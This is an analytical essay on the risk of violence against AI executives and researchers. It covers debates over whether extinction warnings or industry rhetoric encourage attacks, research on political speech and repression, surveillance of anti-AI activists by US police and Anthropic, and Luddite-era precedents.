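Veilleux-Lepage does not try to predict how many attacks will happen, when, or who will commit them. Some readers have overstated what his work shows. The Miami Herald reported that the study "found that grievances are shifting from executives to local officials", but he had not tested any data on such a shift and was reasoning mainly from the Indianapolis shooting and historical comparisons.

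The theory can still be useful if it indicates where violence is more likely. It implies that attacks should be more common where a data centre has gone ahead over strong objections than where its opponents won. It also implies that compensation and a real right of appeal should reduce violence, even if AI continues to eliminate jobs. If the accountability gap matters as much as Veilleux-Lepage thinks, attacks should become rarer when courts can hold a particular company responsible. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing similar towns or countries, once there are enough cases.

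Veilleux-Lepage's account of possible targets is too broad to help much. It includes executives, researchers, local politicians, contractors, conferences, laboratories and power substations, so almost any attack connected with AI would seem to confirm his theory. A long period without attacks would not refute it either, because the conditions it describes are not sufficient for violence. A researcher deciding how worried to be would need these targets ranked by likelihood, but Veilleux-Lepage ranks them only roughly, by how prominent and how well protected they are.

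Testing the theory would also require a comprehensive database of attacks, which researchers still lack. Veilleux-Lepage relies on past cases, most of which involve a technology or industry that did provoke violence. Cash machines, shipping containers and spreadsheets also changed or eliminated a great deal of work, without any well-known campaign of violence against their inventors. Comparing them with the violent cases might show why only some technologies provoke violence. Looking only at the violent cases makes violence seem a more normal response to new technology than it is.

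Most of his cases also come from North America, Britain and western Europe. He acknowledges this, and expects grievances about AI to take other forms in China, India and the Gulf states, which have different news media, state capacity and laws on political violence. According to Lubrano, a Latin American eco-extremist network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild emerged in 2011, claimed 48 attacks and appears to have become less active in recent years. It began more than a decade before ChatGPT and seems to have declined as AI spread, which is the opposite of what a theory based on the speed of AI would predict.

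## The dispute over whose words encourage attacks

Within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, both sides of the argument about AI were blaming each other's language for it. Supporters of the industry said warnings of human extinction had made violence look justified. Critics answered that AI executives had issued many of the same warnings, and had told workers they would soon lose their jobs to a technology nobody could stop.

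### The charge against extinction warnings

Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" with a dark view of humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other supporters of the industry, in the White House and Silicon Valley, accused AI's detractors of spreading a climate of fear.

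Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose. She accepts that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but thinks the language is dangerous anyway.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes a claim about logic, which is that people who believe in the danger have "no logical ceiling on justified action". On this view their condemnations of violence may be sincere, but they contradict what they believe. The inference from the warning to the attack needs five premises:

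1. Continued work on AI will probably kill everyone.
2. A small number of identifiable people are responsible for that work.
3. Force is permissible against people who are about to cause many deaths, even if they do not intend to.
4. Force against these particular people would prevent the deaths, or make them much less likely.
5. Nothing less harmful would work in time.

Those who warn of extinction say the danger is real, and many of them name the people they hold responsible. But they deny that attacking those people would help and that peaceful politics is hopeless. An argument for violence as self-defence needs both of those claims to be true. If an attack would not help, it cannot be justified as self-defence, just as a bystander may not shoot a reckless driver if the car will carry on down the hill anyway.

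Dossier gets past this by assuming that the people issuing the warnings are utilitarians, for whom a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. But a utilitarian also has to ask whether the response would work, and a counterproductive response does more harm when the danger is greater. The argument does have some force against people who say that everybody is about to die and that politics has already failed, because they have accepted most of its premises.

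### Whether lone violence could stop AI

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mainly replies that nobody can stop AI by attacking an individual. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, he argues, the company would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would take jobs elsewhere. No single researcher's knowledge is indispensable, because if one died, someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. Slowing the field a little would not save a proportionate number of lives either. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he writes, would only slightly delay everyone's death.

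Yudkowsky compares violence to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was. One reader objected that this misses how an attacker probably thinks. Altman does have some influence over AI, so an attacker could imagine that removing him would gain time. The reader suggested that a better comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer. The objection is sound and exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's reply, since he concedes that less research would mean a little more time. He would have to answer that an attack would make the movement lose the political support it needs to use that time.

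Some enthusiasts for faster AI development have been taunting people who fear extinction from AI, daring them to prove their sincerity by attacking something. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by Zvi, a blogger who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, collects examples. One person asked Elmore why she did not bomb a data centre, and another argued that anyone who expected AI leaders and researchers to cause extinction should consider assassination "clearly justified". Yudkowsky infers that the people doing the taunting expect violence to help their own side. Zvi describes the taunts as a trap, because those who endorse violence discredit themselves and those who refuse can be dismissed as insincere.

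Yudkowsky is more confident that violence damages a cause than the evidence warrants. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about peaceful or violent protests. Peaceful protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, but the margin of error included a modest gain, so the experiments showed neither a clear benefit nor serious harm. An attempt to kill someone might well do more damage than the protests described in these experiments.

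Practical arguments against violence leave some readers uneasy because they seem to imply that murder would be acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky rejects that implication, and Zvi writes that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Zvi explains the emphasis on practical arguments by saying that almost everybody already agrees violence is immoral. *Taking political violence seriously*, written in response to him, argues that flat condemnation does little for people who feel drawn to violence, as a friend of its writer does. Such a person needs to hear why violence would fail, so the practical argument may be the most likely to protect a researcher, even though it sounds the coldest.

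### The Time article

Accusers most often cite Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), which Time published. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by agreement between governments. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if enforcing the ban required it.

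Critics have often shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, though he did not use those words. He was describing what states might do to a government that defied a treaty, and he later explained that he had spelled it out because vague threats have started wars. In his 2026 essay he distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying the law, from private attacks such as firebombing, which nobody can reliably avoid. He writes that Altman should have no fear of violence beyond what the law threatens against everyone.

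One reader replied that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament had a better claim than Charles I to be enforcing the law when it took up arms against him. That is a reasonable point about civil wars, but it doesn't apply to a man acting alone, without an institution like Parliament behind him. An older remark of Yudkowsky's, in which he imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons against a rogue state, is harder to defend. He has withdrawn it and apologised.

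The Time article does not support private attacks, but it is far from mild. It warns that everyone, including children, will die if the work continues, and it looks to treaties for a remedy. A frightened reader could accept the warning but have no faith in governments or their treaties, and so see no remedy at all.

### The charge against the industry

Altman asked for calmer language after the attack, but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that AI executives had used alarming language themselves. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and a year before the attack he compared the effort to build it with the Manhattan Project. Elon Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon" in 2014. If talk of extinction encourages violence, the executives have been encouraging it for a decade, with larger audiences than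 most activists have.

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, holds industry leaders largely responsible for the apocalyptic tone. She argues that people who expect a catastrophe tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme action. She draws parallels with Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Both are poor comparisons for a chief executive testifying to the Senate, because the leaders of those movements tell followers to kill.

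Industry leaders have also made predictions about work. Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expected it to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, observed that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations and are also causing some of the backlash. Brian Merchant, a technology critic quoted in The Week's *AI*, said executives seem shocked that the public finally listened. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said that describing AI as inevitable can create desperation.

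Talk of inevitability is the more plausible danger, because it implies that voting is useless. Wright sees no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments did more to provoke Moreno-Gama than the perception that powerful people were denying those arguments a fair hearing. Platformer lists OpenAI's own political efforts, including lobbying against a California safety bill and backing an Illinois bill to limit its liability for serious harm. Neither writer offers evidence that the suspect had any of this in mind, and the published extracts from his writing are about extinction.

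Some critics on the left doubt that the warnings are honest. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who talk about extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. That may describe some executives, but it fits the researchers badly, because their statements seem unlikely to please investors. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

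### How executives have answered

Altman first suspected the press. A few days before the attack, the New Yorker had published a long investigation of his honesty. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes a blog post in which he called the investigation "incendiary" and said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted calling it incendiary. The article is an unlikely cause, since Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's forum about two years earlier and had talked about attacking executives months before it appeared.

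Lehane admitted that the industry had communicated badly and said it needed to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. He also criticised optimists who promise everyone a beach house. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win.

Executives showed little sign of becoming less alarming afterwards. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but wrote in the same post that fear of AI was justified. By September he and Musk were backing Amodei's call for companies to slow down. A company that believes its product is dangerous can hardly stop saying so, and it would deserve distrust if it hid the danger to protect its staff. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) makes a fair request that both executives and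 activists tone down their warnings, but doesn't specify which statements they should drop.

### What research finds about heated speech

Studies of political speech suggest that it can increase violence in some conditions, and that its effects are easy to exaggerate.

Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) reports survey experiments in which some Americans read political messages containing mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, while others read neutral versions. The violent wording increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (2021), Clayton, Davis and colleagues repeatedly showed participants Donald Trump's attacks on the legitimacy of the 2020 election. Seeing the attacks had no measurable effect on support for political violence but reduced confidence in elections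 among people who approved of Trump. This loss of confidence could matter in the long run if people who stop trusting elections become more tolerant of violence.

The best evidence on actual violence, rather than approval of it, comes from Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), a study of the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal of the radio station RTLM in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare places that differed mainly in whether people could hear it. He attributed about 10% of participation in the killing, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. RTLM told Hutu listeners that Tutsi were a mortal threat and openly urged them to kill, while the authorities were already organising massacres. AI's critics and executives have described AI as a mortal threat, but they have not told people to kill or organised a militia.

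Such research can mislead if it doesn't allow for population, as a widely quoted American finding shows. The political scientists Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers reported in 2019 that hate incidents rose by 226% in counties where Trump had held a rally. The economists Lilley and Wheaton applied the same method to Hillary Clinton's rallies and found an even larger increase. Candidates hold rallies in populous places, which also report more hate incidents. Once Lilley and Wheaton allowed for population, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

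None of these studies isolated the effect of a sincere warning about a danger. Kalmoe's is probably the closest to the AI case, because it suggests that the same words can affect the few people with a tendency to aggression while leaving most people unmoved. The effect it found, however, was only a change in survey answers.

### What a few attackers can show about causes

Fear of extinction probably motivated only two of the incidents since 2025. If calmer language would have led to one such incident on average over the same period, chance alone would still produce two or more about a quarter of the time. Two incidents are therefore too few to show whether the warnings doubled the risk or had no effect.

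The details of a single case don't settle the dispute either. Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's forum posts as evidence of a long radicalisation by extinction rhetoric. Zvi points out that the same posts would exist if the suspect was already frightened and went looking for people who agreed with him. His lawyer's account of acute psychosis adds another possible cause. People who accuse each other of "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack by some unpredictable stranger more likely, therefore can't be proved wrong about any one attack. They could be proved wrong with a large number of cases, but nobody has that many.

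Speech more plausibly affects whom an attacker chooses. Someone who had never heard AI linked with extinction would have had little reason to go to Altman's house with a firebomb, though he might have taken up another cause. Researchers are therefore safer when people talk about a dangerous technology than when they talk about guilty individuals. Zvi makes a similar distinction. He accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" from those who believe it, because it describes cause and effect, but he wants his allies to stop calling people at AI companies evil or murderers, even if they think the words are accurate. By that standard, talk of a "Nuremberg trial" for AI company employees is worse than a high estimate of the chance of extinction.

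### Whether a sincere warning can be at fault

Wright separates moral responsibility from causal influence. A speaker isn't to blame for a crime he neither intended nor encouraged, but his words may still have made it more likely, and a conscientious speaker would want to know whether they did. One of Zvi's readers disagreed, noting that courts jail drunk drivers who kill people without meaning to, because the deaths were foreseeable. The comparison is weak because a drunk driver causes the death himself and his driving has no public benefit, whereas an attacker who has read a warning makes his own decision, and a true warning may save many lives.

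Yudkowsky accepts that leaders must ask their followers to stay peaceful, but says no movement can be expected to persuade all of them when some are mentally ill. He argues that falling silent would let any unstable person decide what everyone else may discuss. This argument is persuasive if the warning is honest and has a reasonable basis. It doesn't defend speakers who exaggerate the danger to raise money or who taunt frightened people for not being violent. A sincere speaker can also be careless, for example by claiming certainty the evidence doesn't support, or by declaring that politics has failed when it hasn't.

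Some harmful speech expresses no opinion about AI. Two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported a possible second attack on Altman's home, which OpenAI later said had nothing to do with him. The article included his address and a photograph of the house.

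## The view that treating opponents as a threat makes violence likelier

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, and Mauro Lubrano both take the threat of anti-technology violence seriously. They also think governments could make it worse by treating political disputes, such as whether to build a data centre, as security threats to be met with policing and surveillance, a practice known as securitisation.

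Lubrano argues that officials who confuse critics with extremists would seem to confirm the extremists' claim that the powerful use technology to watch and control everyone else. The arsonists in Meudon gave mass surveillance as one of their reasons. Abrams thinks some people turn to violence when they stop trusting government, so wider surveillance could strengthen the hostility it was meant to contain. She also fears that officials would use any violence to justify more repression. Civil-liberties lawyers object to surveillance even if it makes nobody violent, because people who think the police are reading their posts may stop taking part in politics.

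Neither Abrams nor Lubrano cites a study of how monitoring affects opponents of AI. Most of the monitoring became public only in late May 2026 or later, after eight of the nine incidents with a plausible link to AI, so public knowledge of it is very unlikely to have caused those eight. Abrams and Lubrano are predicting how people will act now that they know about the monitoring.

### What US authorities have done

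WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In one report, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that AI might fuel large protests within five years, which could turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED found no such term in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide to domestic extremism.

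The danger of a new category is that police will put peaceful people in it. The idea is not necessarily bad, and Lubrano himself wants researchers to use such a category.

In December 2025, for example, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department, wrote in a confidential bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres in the region. They admitted that they had no specific information about any plan. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) quotes the bulletin at length.

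Some of the analysts' evidence was weak, such as an anarchist blog's call for a "Butlerian Jihad" (the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels), illustrated with a cartoon of a computer pierced by arrows. Other evidence deserved a closer look. The analysts said that people commenting on a Facebook meme about sabotage had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that users who seemed to be local had talked about sabotaging data centres or burning them down.

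The analysts then listed signs that the threat might be growing, including small acts of vandalism but also calls for boycotts, "disruptive First Amendment activity" (the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest) and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". By that standard, an ordinary public meeting about a data centre could count as a warning sign of terrorism. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil-rights lawyer, told The Intercept that the analysts had made legitimate political concerns look like "a breeding ground for something more sinister".

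The police replied that such assessments help agencies prepare for threats and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. The Intercept reports no arrests resulting from the bulletin. Police also have ordinary reasons to want advance notice of a large protest, but they could get it without listing complaints about electricity prices under violent extremism.

Fusion centres have a poor record in this area. In *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012), a US Senate subcommittee reviewed 610 reports that Homeland Security staff had drafted at the centres over 13 months. It could not identify one that had helped to disrupt an active terrorist plot. The department called the findings out of date at the time, and they are now more than a decade old. But the centres have continued to produce similar reports about other causes. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring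 Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes bulletins on opponents of Flock's licence-plate cameras. One cited talk of sabotage on a neo-Nazi forum, with no indication that neo-Nazis had attacked a camera.

### Opponents of AI in federal counterterrorism strategy

Federal policy gives police a reason to focus mainly on the left. In September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It names anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs as common threads in political violence, and directs investigators towards the violence and those who organise or fund it. WIRED overstates this when it describes the memorandum as an instruction to target anyone with such beliefs. But an investigator who treats anti-capitalism as a warning sign will still find it in much lawful writing about AI companies.

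In May 2026 Sebastian Gorka, who directs counterterrorism policy at the White House, published a strategy that made left-wing extremism one of three top priorities. Lubrano objects that anti-technology violence also attracts eco-fascists and people with no settled ideology, so police who look for it only on the left will miss some of it. He cites figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, showing that left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 36% of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in 2025. Most of their attacks damaged property and few hurt anyone. Officials who based a strategy on that share alone would overestimate the danger to people, including researchers.

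The government also has closer ties to the industry than it had to most earlier targets of protest. Abrams notes that the Justice Department has called Elon Musk's company xAI "vital" to national security. Some groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. In the American Prospect, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw warns that this would give AI companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom agencies consider a threat. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards, though Boguslaw describes it as a booster of AI. Its president is Brad Carson, whose funds supported safety candidates in the midterms. People who want stricter rules for AI can therefore ask for a measure that might expose AI's opponents to more surveillance.

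Such surveillance also draws objections from the right. *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, published in the John Birch Society's magazine The New American, complains that the label can cover "ordinary citizens simply saying 'no'".

### What Anthropic has done

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Much of his evidence came from the company's own staff. In a podcast recorded the previous year, a security manager described how Samdesk, a firm that detects risks from online information, had warned Anthropic that a protest would start an hour early. The company took its executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said he wanted security work to become "predictive and preventative".

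In a more troubling case, Anthropic advertised in August 2026 for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The advertisement listed activism as one of those threats, alongside terrorism and crime.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a science fiction term that does not appear in his quotations from the company. The term also overstates the hotel story, in which nobody stopped the protesters from marching. A company can reasonably route an executive around a crowd, but an analyst whose job covers both terrorism and activism could easily start keeping files on people who have only protested peacefully. The published evidence does not show how Anthropic decides whom to track or when it deletes their records.

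Anthropic did not respond to the American Prospect's request for comment. The closest it has come to a public explanation was in July, when it told the Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal found that Anthropic was already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents the company reported to police.

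A chatbot company can also see what users tell its chatbot. In 2025 Anthropic told San Francisco police that a Claude user had said he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). The company said he was going to kill everyone at Anthropic but withheld the messages from police, citing its own policy. Police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking.

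Reporting him was reasonable, because he had named a target and claimed to have a weapon. Withholding the messages is harder to defend, because the police then had to rely on the judgement of a company that was also the alleged target, though a company may want a warrant before it hands over private conversations. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also expected AI companies to report more harmless people as they become more hated.

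### The case for watching

Supporters of monitoring can cite the attacks of April 2026 and the threats to employees that followed. Ellis and colleagues reported that the man who brought an envelope to Anthropic's headquarters that month got in by walking closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. The guard could not have known that the man would not be violent.

Employers have a duty to protect their staff, and they can't do it well if they wait for an attack. A single hostile email usually reveals very little. Someone who sends ten, then applies for a job under a false name, then appears in the lobby is much more worrying, but only a company that keeps records will notice the pattern. Lubrano accepts this and recommends that companies assess threats and improve security for their leaders and staff. He wants police to do this work with others.

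Early detection has also led to arrests. Italian police arrested the man in Rome before any alleged attack, and the FBI said it had disrupted the plot against the martial arts event outside the White House. These cases show that police can intervene before anyone is hurt, although it is hard to know what either suspect would have done otherwise, and AI was a minor grievance in both. Both suspects were accused of preparing for violence, so the cases are not a good argument for tracking people who only complain about their electricity bills.

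### Whether repression radicalises

Studies of repression give Abrams and Lubrano some support, but most concern harsher measures than reading social media posts.

In *Crowds, Context and Identity* (2000), the psychologists Stott and Drury examined the London riot of March 1990 against the poll tax, a flat local tax. Many protesters had not intended to fight. After police charged the crowd without separating peaceful people from violent ones, participants who had felt little in common began to see themselves as one group and to regard resistance as legitimate. The study relied heavily on the accounts of participants, who had reason to blame the police. It also describes changes over a few hours, whereas monitoring might affect people over years.

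In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) tested whether the risk of new attacks rose or fell after six British measures between 1969 and 1992. They found more evidence that the measures raised the risk than that they lowered it. Only Operation Motorman, a large military operation in 1972, had a clear deterrent effect. But Northern Ireland had an armed insurgency with substantial local support, and measures such as imprisonment without trial affected whole communities.

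The most relevant study may be Moore's *Repression and Dissent* (1998), which found that government opponents in Peru and Sri Lanka tended to turn to violence after the state repressed peaceful protest, and to peaceful protest after it repressed violence. If the same holds for AI, prosecuting arsonists should do little harm, but making ordinary protest risky could lead to violence.

Surveillance may more often lead to silence. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that people looked up fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. However, the simulation by Thomas and colleagues suggested that fewer protests would not prove that people were content.

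### The prosecutions of radical environmentalists

The closest American precedent is the campaign against environmental saboteurs in the 2000s. In 2005 a senior FBI official called eco-terrorism and the animal-rights movement the country's leading domestic terrorism threat, though their American attacks had damaged property but killed no one. That December, in an investigation called Operation Backfire, FBI agents began arresting members of a cell that had burned buildings in the western United States between 1996 and 2001, including part of a ski resort at Vail, Colorado. A former member had secretly recorded his friends for the government, and most of the defendants pleaded guilty. In 2007 a judge sentenced ten of them to roughly three to thirteen years in prison, and lengthened some of the sentences by treating the arsons as terrorism.

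Activists called the crackdown the "Green Scare" and warned that it would drive people underground. No wave of revenge followed, and environmental arson became less common in the United States over the next decade. This counts against any simple claim that repression causes violence, but it isn't clear evidence of deterrence, because the cell had stopped its attacks about four years before the arrests and a federal law against animal-rights campaigns took effect in the same period.

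Operation Backfire targeted people who had set fires, but other investigations were less careful. An FBI informant who called herself Anna befriended Eric McDavid, a young activist, and gave his small group money, a cabin and encouragement while they discussed bombing a dam and other targets. In 2008 a court sentenced him to almost 20 years in prison. He was freed in January 2015, after prosecutors admitted that the government had failed to hand over documents that might have helped his defence.

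In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of Greenpeace, the animal-rights group PETA and other organisations. He did not find that agents had chosen the groups for their political views, but he judged the grounds for some investigations weak. The FBI had also classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism. No known attack resulted, but an activist who remembers this has less reason to believe the FBI when it warns of a real danger.

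### Holding a belief and preparing an attack

Professionals who assess threats look mainly at behaviour. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent public figures in the United States since 1949, or had approached them with a weapon. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Many people who do make threats never attack, so Fein and Vossekuil distinguish making a threat from posing one.

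*Contemporary Threat Management* (Calhoun and Weston, 2003) describes a path that runs from a grievance to the idea of violence, then to research and planning, preparation, an attempt to get past security, and an attack. Most people with a grievance never go further. Investigators therefore look for signs of movement along the path, such as seeking a home address, buying a weapon for the purpose, or visiting a building to see how its guards work.

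Another reason to look at behaviour is that even a fairly accurate screening method would flag mostly harmless people. Roughly 26 million American voters think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. If one in a million of them were planning an attack, there would be 26 planners. A method that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would identify 23 dangerous people and about 260,000 harmless ones. Police would have to investigate roughly 11,000 people to find each planner. They would have a far shorter list if they started with people who have looked for a researcher's address and bought a weapon.

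For AI, the line might look like this.

| What someone does | What it shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that AI will kill everyone, criticises electricity prices or urges a boycott | A belief or lawful politics | None |
| Writes that data centres should burn | Approval of violence, with no sign of a plan | Look for a named target, a date or a weapon, and stop if there is none |
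| Fixates on one researcher and looks for her address, or asks others about attacking her | Possible research and planning | Warn her, assess the person and follow the case over time |
| Buys a weapon for an attack, watches her home or tests an entrance | Preparation | Call the police at once |

Open lawbreaking at a protest, such as blocking a door, is not preparation for murder and need not be treated as a step on this path. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported arrests outside the company's headquarters on 19 November. The police were using ordinary powers against people they could see.

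The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because speech is often the first evidence of a plan. Daniel Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction put him in the first row. The question he asked about violence on Stop AI's forum belonged in the third, even though it was only speech. The list of names and addresses that police say he carried was even stronger evidence of a plan.

Friends are often better placed than police to notice such a change. Gill, Horgan and Deckert's *Bombing Alone* (2014) found that 64% of 119 lone-actor terrorists had told family or friends what they intended to do. Whether those people speak up depends partly on trust. In a survey of 300 Muslim Americans in New York, Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010) found that those who thought the police treated people fairly were more willing to cooperate against terrorism. Stop AI went to the police and the companies when it feared that Sam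 Kirchner was dangerous. A member who expects such a report to put all her friends under surveillance may decide not to make it.

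## What earlier attacks on technologists show

In several earlier campaigns, people attacked a technology, its owners or the people who developed it. In most of these cases, broad movements damaged machines, while individuals and very small groups were more willing to attack people. The best known campaign is that of the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines. In 1812 the British government had perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen available to stop them.

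### The Luddites and the mill owners

The Luddites of Nottinghamshire objected mainly to employers who cut piece rates or used "wide frames" to make cheap, inferior stockings. Randall (2006) notes in *Engines of Mischief* that knitters had long accepted the same frames for other products. The Luddites usually spared the property of employers who agreed to pay the approved prices, but there were exceptions. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes men who hit a knitter named George Ball and broke five frames in his workshop, even though all five frames were working at the full price.

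Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that workers often broke machines because the machines belonged to their employer, whether or not they threatened anyone's job. In 1789, striking miners near Newcastle smashed the pumping engines that made deep mining possible. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". People who want better terms from an employer have a reason not to kill him, because they need him to grant those terms.

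In Yorkshire the conflict was more desperate. The croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced machines that would eliminate their trade, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed the laws protecting it. By early April 1812 the croppers had forced most small workshops to give up the machines. They then attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, where Cartwright and a guard of soldiers drove them off and fatally wounded two. Six days later someone shot at Cartwright and missed. Nine days after that, attackers killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market.

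The *Leeds Mercury* thought the Luddites had shot Horsfall because his mill was too well defended to attack. If so, this was an early case of target substitution, in which protecting the machines put a person in danger. Personal hatred may also explain the shooting, since Horsfall helped lead the local campaign against the Luddites and had allegedly boasted that he would ride through their blood.

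Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power-loom mills in daylight. At Middleton, the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill killed five people. The crowd then wrecked the furniture in the homes of Burton's employees and returned the next day to destroy his house. Ordinary staff could suffer for working at a hated company, but the Luddites did not set out to kill them.

The Luddites also attacked two inventors' factories. In March 1812 men threw lighted torches into the Stockport factory of William Radcliffe, who had developed a machine for preparing cotton yarn. Four years later Luddites in Loughborough shot and wounded a guard and smashed more than 50 lace machines belonging to John Heathcoat, their inventor. Both men were factory owners as well as inventors, and neither attack seems to have been an attempt to kill them. The Luddites apparently cared more about who used a machine against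 them than about who had designed it. Most AI researchers don't own the systems they build or decide whose jobs those systems replace.

Whole communities supported the Luddites. Nottingham's authorities could not find informers even with £2,000 to offer in rewards, and neither of the men who died after the Rawfolds attack worked in the wool trade. Some people in these communities also applauded murder. In May 1812 John Bellingham, who had a private grievance against the government, shot dead the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and a crowd in Nottingham celebrated with a band.

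Negotiation reduced the violence for a time. Attacks in Nottinghamshire became less frequent after employers agreed to discuss prices in late 1811, and increased again when many of them ignored the agreement. That fits the view that people who are getting results have little reason to use violence. The knitters later collected more than 10,000 signatures for a law to regulate their trade, but even during that campaign, two men shot and wounded William Trentham, an employer who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. The House of Lords rejected the proposed law.

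The state ended the campaign by force. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in early 1812, although Nottingham's town clerk had warned that witnesses would not give evidence that could hang someone. Troops and fortified mills stopped most of the machine-breaking by the end of April. Raids for weapons and attempts to murder magistrates and army officers followed, so repression seems to have shifted the violence towards people for several months. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives, and Luddism largely ceased until a smaller revival in 1816. The government had lifted wartime restrictions on trade in June 1812, which may have helped end the campaign.

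### Threshing machines and the Swing Riots

In 1830 English farm labourers rioted in the name of "Captain Swing", another imaginary leader. They particularly hated threshing machines, which separated grain from chaff and replaced work that had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

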